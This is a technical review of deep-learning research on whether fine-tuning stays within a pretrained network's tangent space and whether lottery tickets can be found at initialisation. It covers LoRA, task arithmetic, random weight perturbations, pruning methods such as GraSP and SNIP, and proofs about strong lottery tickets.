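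They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using *LoRA*, a common way to fine-tune with fewer resources. LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed, adds the product BA of two much thinner matrices, and trains only B and A. The table shows their results on SST-2, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The third column shows how far the fine-tuned model's outputs were from those of its linearised version.

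| Penalty λ | Distance from pretrained weights | Gap in outputs | Accuracy of fine-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.71 | 89.3 |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.79 | 91.6 |

A strong penalty brought the two models closer together, and at λ = 10 it hardly affected accuracy. But with λ between 0.1 and 2, the gap was larger than with no penalty, even though the weights had moved less. So keeping the weights close to where they started didn't reliably make fine-tuning more linear. On CoLA, a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the gap fell from 1.47 without a penalty to 1.12 at λ = 10, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

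Without the penalty, the two models' predictions on SST-2 had a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of 0.54. The divergence is about 0.55 when one model gives a label a probability of 90% and the other gives it 40%. If the reported figure is an average over examples, ordinary fine-tuning had moved the model well away from its linear approximation. The accuracies are also for the fine-tuned model, so they don't measure how well the linearised one would do in its place. The evidence supports a weaker claim than the title: a penalty can make fine-tuning somewhat more linear with little loss of accuracy.

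The pretrained kernel can still be useful for prediction. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it on just 32 training examples per task, then calculated its *condition number*, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. With LoRA on the same two layers, ranking the four tasks they compared by condition number gave the same order as ranking them by held-out loss after fine-tuning.

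The condition number was much less informative within a task. On Yelp reviews, adding a second layer to the first raised it from 274 to 4,167 but changed accuracy only from 88.20% to 88.24%. The researchers say that comparisons should keep the kind and number of trained parameters the same, because the constant ought to change with them. The condition number can help to rank tasks, as the initial kernel did for convolutional networks, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning is linear.

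LoRA also changes which functions the tangent space contains. It usually starts with B = 0, and the change in the weight matrix is then

(B + ΔB)(A + ΔA) = ΔB · A + ΔB · ΔA

The last term is second-order, so the linear approximation in A and B keeps only ΔB · A. For a 768 × 768 matrix, with 8 columns in B and 8 rows in A, that leaves 6,144 adjustable numbers instead of the full matrix's 589,824. The functions they can produce depend on the random draw of A.

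Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, use the linear approximation to choose better starting values for A and B. For squared loss, they calculate the smallest weight change that best fits the data in the linearised full model, then pick A and B so that LoRA can reproduce its effect on the outputs as closely as possible. On standard language benchmarks, their method trained faster and reached better results than other versions of LoRA. This suggests that the approximation is useful near the pretrained weights, where the method applies it. The approximation doesn't have to hold until the end of fine-tuning for the method to work, because fine-tuning can still correct a starting point that is only roughly right.

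### Adding fine-tuned changes together

*Task arithmetic* offers a different test because it depends on how separate weight changes combine. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on task A changes its weights by a *task vector* τ_A, and fine-tuning another copy on task B gives τ_B. Adding both vectors to the pretrained weights can give one model that does both tasks, and subtracting one can remove the corresponding ability.

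In a linearised model, the effects of the two changes on the output simply add up:

f_lin(x, θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) = f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · τ_A + ∇f(x, θ₀) · τ_B

On an input from task A, the last term is interference, which is zero only if τ_B leaves the output on that input unchanged. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) calls the desired property *weight disentanglement*, meaning that each task vector affects the model only on inputs from its own task. Linearity makes the effects of the task vectors add up, but it doesn't guarantee this property.

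Ortiz-Jiménez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, studied this with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. They found that fine-tuning the linearised model, and using it in its linearised form, improved both disentanglement and the combined models. This benefit is evidence that ordinary fine-tuning isn't linear, because linearising the original model would have made little difference if it had stayed close to its linear approximation.

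They also applied task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning in the linearised model. Accuracy fell considerably because the vectors relied on nonlinear effects that the approximation leaves out. Training the linearised model directly recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the result was still somewhat less accurate on individual tasks than an ordinarily fine-tuned model. So the tangent space at the pretrained weights contains good functions for these tasks, even though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't stay in it.

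Porrello and colleagues use linearity to reduce the interference. In the linearised model, the average squared effect of τ_B on task A's inputs is

τ_Bᵀ G_A τ_B, where G_A is the average of ∇f(x, θ₀)ᵀ ∇f(x, θ₀) over those inputs

They add this as a penalty while training τ_B. Once G_A has been computed, training no longer requires task A's data, which helps when the data are private. For a model with 100 million parameters, the exact matrix would have 10 quadrillion entries, so they approximate it one layer at a time with products of two small matrices. They report state-of-the-art results for adding and removing tasks. They also test the penalty in ordinary fine-tuning, but the formula is exact only for the linearised model.

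### Random changes to pretrained weights

If a pretrained model has many good functions close by, we might find some without gradient descent. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to every weight of a pretrained language model and checked whether it got better at particular tasks. They define the density of good solutions as

δ(m) = probability that s(θ₀ + ε) ≥ s(θ₀) + m

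where s is the score on a task, m is the required improvement, and each entry of ε is a normal random number with a standard deviation of 0.005.

Density rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family. Of 500 random perturbations of each model, none matched the original accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at 0.5 billion parameters, while 64% matched or beat it at 32 billion. On Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Some of this need not reflect any new skill, because if noise changed a few answers at random, with no effect on average, about half of the perturbed models would match or beat the original. The clearest finding is that random noise harms small models but mostly leaves large ones unharmed.

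RandOpt gives better evidence for nearby experts because it selects the best perturbations on one set of problems and tests them on another. It draws 5,000 perturbations, scores each on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50 and combines their test answers by voting. Gan and Isola tried it on Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks in maths, programming, story writing and chemistry. With equal training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat three standard methods: two kinds of reinforcement learning (PPO and GRPO) and evolution strategies, which improve a model through repeated rounds of random changes.

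Voting accounts for a good part of this success. RandOpt used 50 answers per question, while the reinforcement learning methods in the main comparison used one. With voting, all three standard methods reached about 79% on Countdown with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. A RandOpt run on the same task with 2,000 perturbations reached 70% in just over three minutes on a large cluster. The single best perturbation did much worse than the vote of 50, though it still clearly improved on the original in the models tested.

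Many of the gains were also superficial. When a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters was tested on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the improvement came from questions it had already answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. Gan and Isola note that some of the gains from reinforcement learning also came from better formatting.

The perturbations tended to raise the score on some tasks and lower it on others, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Random perturbations of untrained models almost never worked at any size, and they didn't improve a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters either.

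Gan and Isola reproduced the contrast in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Before training, small perturbations hardly changed its predictions. After training on many kinds of curve, perturbations produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. After training on straight lines only, the network already fitted the line, and perturbing it didn't help.

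Lžičař later examined how easy such experts are to find in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*. The audit used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four samples of Countdown problems. It compared random perturbations of the kind Gan and Isola used with a search restricted to a few directions, all within a fixed set of eight, and gave both the same number of trials. When the model had to be chosen before the test, the restricted search did better on two samples and worse on two. Using the test answers to choose the model gave better results, but that isn't possible in practice. So good perturbations existed, but scoring them on a limited set of examples didn't reliably identify them. The audit covers only one model and one task, so it doesn't settle how well RandOpt works elsewhere.

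Gan and Isola contrast their finding that good solutions are common around pretrained weights with the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which good starting points are rare among random weights. The solutions they find change every weight and need no mask, so they aren't tickets in Frankle and Carbin's sense. They are closer to Wentworth's proposal, where a ticket is a change Δθ to all the weights.

However, counting good perturbations doesn't test whether the model is linear over that distance. A direct test would be to add and subtract the same perturbation. In a linearised model, this would change every output by equal and opposite amounts.

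### Small families of changes

Other experiments restrict which changes fine-tuning can make. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) replaced LoRA with one trained vector per layer, and added the same vector to the layer's internal signals for every input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while LoRA reached 74.5%. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vectors contained about 40,000 trained numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

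Gröger and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already has the ability and needs only a push in the right direction, and they suggest that this also explains Gan and Isola's results. The same push can be enough for many inputs because the later layers process it together with each input. That processing is nonlinear, so the method doesn't confine the model to a tangent space, and neither did training 750 numbers in the intrinsic-dimension experiment.

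Their analysis of ordinary LoRA also allows other explanations. Keeping only the part of LoRA's change that is the same for every input preserved 85% of the gain on the 17 tasks, but removing that part still left 61%. The shared part is therefore enough for most of the gain, but it isn't the only way to get it. Keeping only the shared part preserved less of the gain, 74%, when the model had to learn an arbitrary rule, such as a letter cipher, that pretraining couldn't have taught it.

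Reinforcement learning seems to make a different kind of small change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of ten language models before and after reinforcement learning, across seven algorithms. Only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed noticeably, although the training included nothing to encourage this. When they trained only those weights and kept the others at their pretrained values, the models matched the accuracy of full training and ended with almost the same weights.

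This resembles a winning ticket because training a small set of weights alone works as well as training all of them, and the researchers again identified the set from a completed run. But the other weights keep their pretrained values instead of being set to zero, so the network is as large as before and still relies on everything it learned in pretraining.

A sparse change also doesn't have to be linear. The number of changed weights doesn't determine how much the gradients change, and a large change to a few weights can alter the features that many others depend on. The number of changed weights can also depend on rounding. Many language models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values near 0.03 are about 0.0001 apart. A much smaller change can disappear when the weight is stored, so an update can look sparser than the training signal behind it.

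### Does the tangent-space reading fit fine-tuning better?

Linearisation works better around pretrained weights than around random ones, at least for tasks that the pretrained model can nearly do already. Such a model starts with a smaller error than a random network, and its gradients are already useful features. Linearised CLIP models were good enough at their tasks to be worth combining, while convolutional networks linearised at random weights often couldn't fit their training images. This comparison is indirect because the models and tasks differ, but Fort's experiments show the same improvement within a single network as training proceeds.

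Better accuracy doesn't mean that fine-tuning selects a function from the tangent space. CLIP's task vectors were much less useful in the linearised model, and RoBERTa's outputs moved away from the linear prediction unless a fairly strong penalty kept them close to it. Malladi's results suggest that whether fine-tuning stays linear depends on the task and the prompt, so one has to check each case. These direct comparisons with a linearised model used networks much smaller than current language models. The experiments by Gan and Isola and by Mukherjee use larger ones, but they don't measure linearity.

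Even when fine-tuning stays linear, it selects among functions near weights that pretraining has already shaped. Wentworth's proposal places the tickets in the tangent space of the *random* network, where pretraining begins. A linear fine-tuning run could support his picture of the final stage of learning, but it can't show that the random initialisation supplied the functions available to fine-tuning.

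## Can the initial tangent kernel pick out winning tickets?

If the tangent space at initialisation explains why a network trains well, it should also help us find winning tickets. The neural tangent kernel governs how the linearised network learns, and we can compute it before training. A mask that preserves this kernel should therefore do about as well as one found by iterative magnitude pruning, and finding it should take much less computation.

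Finding winning tickets with the initial kernel would be good evidence that the kernel contains the information that makes a ticket train well. Failure to find them would be weaker evidence against Wentworth's proposal, because training could select a full network's function from its tangent space even if none of its small subnetworks shared that space.

### How a mask changes the kernel

Each weight contributes one term to the kernel Θ(x, x′), and removing the weight deletes that term. Removing the weight also sets it to zero, which changes the function and therefore its slopes with respect to the remaining weights.

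Both effects appear in the two-parameter network a · ReLU(x − b) at a = 1 and b = 0. For positive inputs, its kernel is xx′ + 1, where xx′ comes from a and 1 comes from b. Masking b doesn't change the function, because b is already zero, but it reduces the kernel to xx′. At the training points x = 1 and x = 2, the rows of the kernel matrix K change from (2, 3) and (3, 5) to (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the eigenvalues become 5 and 0. For positive inputs, the masked network can produce only lines through the origin, so it can't fit (1, 0.5) and (2, 1.5). If we mask a instead, the derivative with respect to b, which is −a for positive inputs, also becomes zero, so the whole kernel is zero even though b can still be trained.

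Gebhart, Saxena and Schrater (2021), in *A Unified Paths Perspective for Pruning at Initialization*, describe the same effect in deeper ReLU networks. A *path* is a chain of connections from an input to an output, and its value v is the product of the weights along it. The network's output adds up the values of all the active paths, each multiplied by its input. The kernel table then splits into

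K = A Π Aᵀ

where A depends on the data, because it records which paths each training input activates. The *path kernel* Π depends only on the architecture and the weights. Its entry for paths p and q is the sum of (v_p/θⱼ)(v_q/θⱼ) over the weights θⱼ that both paths use. Removing one weight cuts every path through it, so all the other weights on those paths lose part of their slopes.

Gebhart and colleagues use the trace of Π, the sum of its diagonal entries, to estimate how fast a network will train. This estimate needs no data, and they report that it predicted the convergence of a range of finite networks. But the trace only gives the sum of the eigenvalues, and how they are spread can matter more. In the example above, masking b lowers the trace of K only from 7 to 5, yet the network can no longer fit the data.

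### Keeping the gradient large

SNIP, the first method designed for pruning before training, scores each weight by |θⱼ · ∂L/∂θⱼ|, an estimate of how much the loss would change if that weight were removed. Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, object that the loss of an untrained network is no better than chance, so there is little reason to preserve it. They designed GraSP to preserve the network's ability to lower the loss instead.

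With very small steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient g. For squared loss with training errors r, this is

‖g‖² = rᵀ K r = Σᵢ λᵢ (uᵢ · r)²

where λᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K. In the two-parameter example, both errors are 0.5 and the gradient is (1.5, −1), and both sides come to 3.25. Keeping the gradient long therefore means keeping the kernel large in the directions of the current errors. GraSP works as follows:

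1. Take a small batch of training images, about ten per class, and compute g.
2. Compute Hg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Software can do this without building H.
3. Give each weight the score −θⱼ(Hg)ⱼ, which is half the estimated change in ‖g‖² from setting that weight to zero.
4. Remove the weights with the highest scores in a single round, and train the rest.

In the example, the scores are −11.5 for a and 0 for b, so GraSP removes b. That is the better choice, but the zero score wrongly implies that removing b does no harm. The formula accounts for the effect of setting a weight to zero but not for losing that weight's own slope.

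Wang and colleagues compared GraSP to random masks and lottery tickets. The table gives test accuracies, in percent, for networks with 5% of their weights left. The rewound tickets start from the weights reached after five passes through the data.

| Network and dataset | Random mask | GraSP | Ticket, original weights | Ticket, rewound | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 89.47 | 93.04 | 92.92 | 93.61 | 94.23 |
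| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 66.36 | 71.23 | 71.44 | 72.87 | 74.16 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 89.75 | 91.39 | 91.06 | 92.46 | 94.80 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 64.72 | 66.50 | 65.02 | 67.28 | 74.64 |

GraSP did about as well as the tickets with original weights, or slightly better. This doesn't show that the initial kernel can pick out winning tickets, because the tickets with original weights weren't winning ones. They fell 1.3 to 9.6 percentage points short of the full network. The rewound tickets beat GraSP in every row.

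### The layer-shuffling test

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, checked whether it matters which individual weights such methods choose. They pruned untrained VGG-16 and ResNet networks with GraSP, SNIP, plain magnitude pruning and SynFlow, which scores a weight by the total size of the paths through it. They then altered the results in three ways:

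- *Shuffling* rearranges the mask at random within each layer, so that only the number of weights kept per layer stays the same.
- *Reinitialisation* keeps the mask and draws new starting weights.
- *Inversion* keeps the weights that the method ranks as least important.

Shuffling didn't lower accuracy for any of the four methods, and sometimes raised it. New starting weights made no difference. Inversion lowered accuracy for every method except GraSP, for which keeping the weights that supposedly contribute least to the gradient worked just as well. By contrast, masks from magnitude pruning after training lost accuracy when shuffled or given new weights.

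The useful part of these masks is therefore the number of weights they keep in each layer, as the earlier work on random tickets also found. For magnitude pruning, even those numbers come from the standard initialisation, which gives different layers weights of different typical sizes. When Frankle and colleagues gave the weights in every layer the same typical size, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning.

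Pruning after training did much better than the early methods. On VGG-16, random pruning matched the full network's accuracy up to 20% sparsity, SNIP and SynFlow up to 59%, and a single round of magnitude pruning after training up to 93.1%. Iterative pruning would probably have matched it at even higher sparsities. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, the early methods all fell short of the full network's accuracy at every sparsity where random pruning did.

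### Matching the kernel itself

GraSP preserves one number computed from the kernel. Liu and Zenke (2020), in *Finding trainable sparse networks through Neural Tangent Transfer*, try to preserve the kernel table itself, which makes their method a closer test of the tangent-space idea. If a sparse network had the same initial outputs and kernel as the full one, then with squared loss their linearised versions would give the same outputs on the training data throughout training. *Neural tangent transfer* therefore minimises

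(1/n) ‖f(X, m ⊙ θ) − f(X, θ₀)‖² + (γ²/n²) ‖K_m − K‖²

where X is a set of n inputs, K_m is the sparse network's kernel table and γ sets how much the kernel counts. The procedure needs no labels:

1. Draw a full network with weights θ₀ and compute its outputs and kernel on a batch of inputs.
2. Copy the weights and mask the smallest ones.
3. Adjust the surviving weights by SGD to lower the sum above, and every few steps choose the mask again from the current magnitudes.
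4. Train the resulting sparse network on the labelled data.

Because step 3 changes the weights, the result isn't a winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense.

These are test accuracies in percent for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In the first two columns of results, every layer keeps the same share of its weights. In the last two, the share can differ between layers.

| Weights kept | Random mask, equal shares | Tangent transfer, equal shares | SNIP, free shares | Tangent transfer, free shares |
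|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.94 | 71.84 | 78.28 | 78.85 |
| 3% | 58.09 | 65.58 | 76.00 | 76.28 |
| 1% | 22.17 | 52.14 | 67.12 | 68.81 |

(Rescaling the random network's weights to make up for the missing ones raised its accuracy at 1% to 37.24%.) When every layer keeps the same share of its weights, the advantage over random masks can't come from the layer proportions, so matching the kernel improves either the choice of individual weights or their values. But letting the shares differ added 7 to 17 points, and SNIP, which doesn't match any kernel, then came within 2 points of neural tangent transfer. These comparisons leave open whether neural tangent transfer could equal iterative magnitude pruning.

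### When the initial weights mislead

Bar and Giryes (2023), in *Pruning at Initialization*, give a mathematical reason why information from initialisation might be enough, and show when it isn't. They point out that masking a linear model is the same problem as *matrix sketching*, which approximates a large matrix product by using only some of its columns.

A linear model's output is Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ. Suppose we draw a fixed number of its weights at random, with replacement, and scale them up to compensate for those left out. The expected error is smallest if the chance of drawing weight i is proportional to |wᵢ| times the typical size of input i. In a linear model, SynFlow's scores are proportional to the same product if we replace its all-ones input with these typical sizes.

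Pruning at initialisation has to use the starting weights w₀, while the model ends up with trained weights w\*. If all inputs have typical size 1, the bound on the expected squared error becomes

(1/s) · Σⱼ|w₀ⱼ| · Σᵢ (w\*ᵢ)² / |w₀ᵢ|

Suppose two weights start at 1 and 0.1, and the mask draws each with probability proportional to its initial size. If training leaves the weights unchanged, the bound is 1.21/s, compared with 2.02/s for drawing them with equal probability. If the second weight grows to 1, the bound rises to 12.1/s, compared with 4/s for equal probabilities. A mask based on initial sizes is therefore good if the weights stay near their starting values, but can be worse than a random one if small weights become large. In Frankle and Carbin's experiments, the weights of winning tickets moved further than the other weights.

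Bar and Giryes extend the bound to linearised networks, whose weights stay close to initialisation. Both versions apply to the error caused by masking a model after training it in full. Neither covers training with the mask already in place, which a winning ticket requires.

They also tested how much masks depend on the data. They replaced the images used to find each mask with random noise, then trained the masked networks on real images. These are the test accuracies in percent for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10:

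| Weights kept | Random mask | GraSP, real images | GraSP, noise | Iterative magnitude pruning, real images | Iterative magnitude pruning, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.04 | 87.28 | 86.30 | 89.63 | 85.46 |
| 5% | 72.08 | 84.37 | 83.61 | 85.99 | 83.07 |
| 2% | 10.00 | 79.53 | 79.59 | 82.46 | 77.97 |

With real images, iterative magnitude pruning scored 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than GraSP. Replacing the images with noise lowered GraSP's score by at most a point but lowered iterative magnitude pruning's by 3 to 4.5 points, which eliminated its lead. So in this network, the lead came from training on the real data.

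The pattern is less clear elsewhere. In VGG-19 with 2% of the weights left, iterative magnitude pruning did slightly worse than GraSP, even with real images. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, GraSP was more than 12 points ahead with 5% and 2% of the weights left. This lead is so unlike the other results that I suspect the two methods ran with different settings, especially since the experiments combined code from several projects.

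### What later comparisons add

*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* compares the methods at a higher sparsity, with 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left. On CIFAR-10, rewound tickets from iterative magnitude pruning reached 80.90% accuracy, SynFlow 70.18%, SNIP 67.73% and GraSP 62.59%. According to the paper, path eXclusion, a 2024 method that uses the tangent kernel to account for interactions between weights, improves on the older methods but still can't rival rewound tickets.

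GraSP estimates the effect of each removal separately, but a better approximation wouldn't fix it, because a long initial gradient is the wrong thing to aim for. In the paper, a direct search for the mask with the longest gradient found masks whose gradients were orders of magnitude longer than those from other methods, but the resulting networks still trained poorly. A long initial gradient guarantees only that the loss starts to fall quickly, and a mask can also lengthen the gradient by making the initial errors worse.

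After 7.5 passes of ordinary training, the paper's best search looks for a mask that keeps the sparse network's outputs close to the full network's. It reached 80.26% accuracy, almost the same as the rewound tickets. Another version searches the untrained network for a mask with a low loss. Its masks did lose accuracy when shuffled or given new weights, so a search can usefully choose individual weights at initialisation. But this search optimises the mask on labelled data, which is a form of training, so the result doesn't show that the useful information was in the network before the search.

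### What the gap implies

The best evidence that tickets depend on training comes from delaying the pruning. Frankle and colleagues pruned networks by magnitude at different points in training, then trained them again on the full schedule. For ResNet-20, magnitude pruning didn't match a ticket rewound to its step 1,000 weights until it was done at step 25,000. For VGG-16, the ticket was rewound to step 2,000 and pruning matched it at step 26,000. The early weights were therefore good enough to train from long before their magnitudes could be used to choose which ones to keep. Random pruning gave the same accuracy at every step, so the longer training before pruning doesn't explain the improvement by itself.

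This shows that magnitudes lack the information early on. The successful search after 7.5 passes, or about 3,000 steps, suggests that some other measurement can reveal it sooner, at least at high sparsity.

Networks such as ResNet-20 may also have no winning tickets at initialisation for the kernel to find. Frankle and colleagues note that, on the original weights, even masks from the end of training can be shuffled without lowering accuracy. The failure to find good tickets there is therefore not specific to the kernel.

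Sparsity itself limits how much of the kernel a mask can preserve. Keeping 1.44% of ResNet-20's roughly 270,000 weights leaves about 3,900, so the sparse network's kernel matrix for the full CIFAR-10 training set has a rank of at most about 3,900, even though it has 500,000 rows. Even a mask that preserved the full kernel perfectly might not give a winning ticket, given how poorly convolutional networks perform when their kernel stays fixed at its initial value.

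A fairer test would use Lenet, which has winning tickets at initialisation, or match the kernel of a larger network at its rewinding step. In either case, the kernel-matched mask and the mask from iterative magnitude pruning should start from the same weights and keep the same number of weights in each layer.

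## Is what a network learns already present at initialisation?

Masks chosen with the initial kernel fall short of the best tickets, but a random network might still contain what it will later learn in some other form. That depends on what "contain" means. A function can be present in an untrained network in at least three ways:

- *As a masked subnetwork*: setting some of the weights to zero leaves a network that computes the function.
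- *In the parameter tangent space*: some parameter change Δθ produces the function in the linearised network.
- *As a probable function*: random parameters are more likely to produce it than most other functions that fit the data.

None of these requires the network to compute the function before training. To do that, the network would need an *active circuit*, a unit or group of units that already responds to, say, dogs while every other weight is in place.

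Random networks probably do have active circuits for very simple features. In Bebchuk and Shavit's network for logical formulas, a unit detects a clause when four of its weights have the right signs. The probability that four random signs contain at most one error is 5/16, or about 31%. For a feature that depends on 20 signs, the probability is 21/2²⁰, or about 0.002%, and each further sign roughly halves it. Wentworth also found it plausible that some neurons detect edges from the start, but not that any detect dogs.

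### Untrained networks with a mask

A good mask can make an untrained network surprisingly accurate. Zhou and colleagues first made masks from a trained copy of the network, keeping the weights that had ended up large without changing sign. They applied these masks to the original random weights and measured the accuracy without further training. Then they optimised the masks directly. They gave each weight its own probability of staying in the network, and used SGD to adjust these probabilities while the weights themselves stayed fixed. In a final version, they also scaled up the remaining weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones. These are the test accuracies in percent:

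| Network and dataset | Mask from a trained copy | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet-300-100, MNIST | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| Conv-2, CIFAR-10 | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Conv-4, CIFAR-10 | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| Conv-6, CIFAR-10 | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

An unmasked random network has about 10% accuracy on either dataset. Learned masks with rescaling came within about 4 percentage points of ordinary training in every case. The masked results are for whichever level of pruning worked best, which slightly favours them.

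Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet with a method called *edge-popup*:

1. Give every connection a fixed random weight and an adjustable score.
2. In each layer, keep the connections with the highest scores, for example the top 30%.
3. Run a batch of labelled images through this subnetwork and compute the loss L.
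4. Update the score of every connection, including the removed ones, so that a removed connection can return.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

For a connection from unit u to unit v, the update is

s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u · w

where s is the score, w the fixed weight, Z_u the output of unit u, I_v the total input to unit v, and α the learning rate. The product (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u is the gradient that SGD would normally use to change the weight. Edge-popup multiplies it by the weight and uses it to change the score. It therefore learns from the same labels and the same kind of gradient as ordinary training.

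In a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million random weights, edge-popup found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet. A trained ResNet-34 of about the same size also reaches 73.3%, while a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. The random weights in this subnetwork all had the same magnitude within a layer and differed only in sign. With normally distributed weights, accuracy fell to 67.95%.

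Accuracy also depended on how many subnetworks were available to choose from. On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues widened the random network while keeping the subnetwork the same size, and accuracy rose. With a wide enough Conv-6, an untrained subnetwork with half the weights matched the accuracy of the trained full network.

Training can find an accurate network among random values without deleting any weights. *Slot Machines* (2021) gives each connection K fixed random values and trains only the choice among them. Lenet-300-100 reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

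Recent work has found sparser subnetworks and tried other architectures. Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, use gates that can be partly open during the search and penalise the expected number of open gates. They report 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 9.5% of a Wide ResNet-50's random weights, whereas edge-popup kept half the weights for the same accuracy. Their masked networks are fairly accurate but don't yet match trained ones. A Swin-T, a type of vision transformer, reached 80% with half its weights, compared with 87.26% after ordinary training, and a masked ResNet-50 reached 83.1%, compared with 91.7% for the much smaller trained ResNet-20 in Frankle's experiments.

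*Double-Scoring* treats the existence of strong lottery tickets as settled and finding them as the remaining problem. It reports that a modified edge-popup finds them reliably, using about as much computation as standard training.

### Why good subnetworks exist

Ramanujan and colleagues gave an informal reason to expect such subnetworks. Suppose each of S subnetworks has a small probability q of being good enough. If they were independent, the probability that none is good enough would be (1 − q)^S, which goes to zero as S grows. But subnetworks share weights, so they aren't independent, and we can't tell from the argument how large the network has to be.

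Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They showed that for any target ReLU network with l layers and weights of limited size, a random network with 2l layers and enough width will, with high probability, have a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's for every input of length at most 1. The required width is polynomial in the size of the target network, the input dimension and 1/ε.

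The proof replaces each target weight with two paths through extra units in the random network. One path handles positive inputs and the other negative ones, because wx = ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx). Each path needs random weights close to the right values. The chance of this is of order ε/d for d inputs, so the network needs many more than d/ε extra units.

Two more papers from 2020 greatly reduced the required width. The table shows how many times wider than the target the random network must be when the target has three layers of 100 units. It omits constants and the effect of the required accuracy, so only the differences in scale are meaningful.

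| Proof | Extra width, for width d and depth l | d = 100, l = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | d⁴l² | 900,000,000 |
| Orseau and colleagues | d log(dl) | 570 |
| Pensia and colleagues | log(dl) | 5.7 |

*Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau et al., 2020) assumes a special hyperbolic distribution for the random weights. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle et al., 2020) proves its result for uniformly distributed weights, and the result also holds for normally distributed ones.

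Pensia's improvement comes from adding random weights instead of looking for a single good one. Suppose the target weight is 0.45 and the random network's weights are 0.62, −0.35, 0.17 and −0.81. The closest single weight, 0.62, is off by 0.17, while 0.62 − 0.35 + 0.17 = 0.44 is off by 0.01.

Four weights have 2⁴ = 16 subset sums, counting the empty one, and 15 weights have 32,768. If the 15 weights are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, their subset sums have an average density of about 8,000 per unit of length near zero. For a target between −0.5 and 0.5, the closest sum is typically within 0.0001. Finding a single weight that close to the target would require drawing about 10,000 random weights. Each additional weight doubles the number of sums and roughly halves the error, so the required width grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. In a ReLU network,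 each number in the sum is the product of the two weights on a path through an extra unit.

*Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) restates the result in terms of total size. A random network with m parameters can be pruned to approximate any network with up to about m/log₂(1/ε) parameters, apart from a constant. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) extends the subset-sum argument to weights stored with limited precision δ. The number of random weights needed for each target weight then grows at most logarithmically in 1/δ.

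### What the theorems leave to the mask

Pensia and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the same random network contains good approximations to every target network of the chosen size. If a target network of that size can recognise dogs, the random network has a subnetwork that does so, and another that mislabels every dog as a cat. The theorem doesn't depend on the task, so it can't show that the random weights suit a particular one.

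Specifying a weight between −1 and 1 to within ε means choosing among about 1/ε values. A mask over n random weights can select any of 2ⁿ subsets, so n must be at least log₂(1/ε), or about 10 if ε is 0.001. Pensia and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for two-layer networks, up to logarithmic factors in the width. Ten yes-or-no choices hold as much information as the target weight written to within 0.001. Since the random weights are the same for every task, all the information about the particular target is in the mask.

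A good mask can also be hard to find. Malach and colleagues point out that an efficient method guaranteed to find the best mask would also solve the general problem of fitting a two-layer ReLU network, which is computationally hard under standard assumptions. Edge-popup works well on images, but it is not guaranteed to find the best mask.

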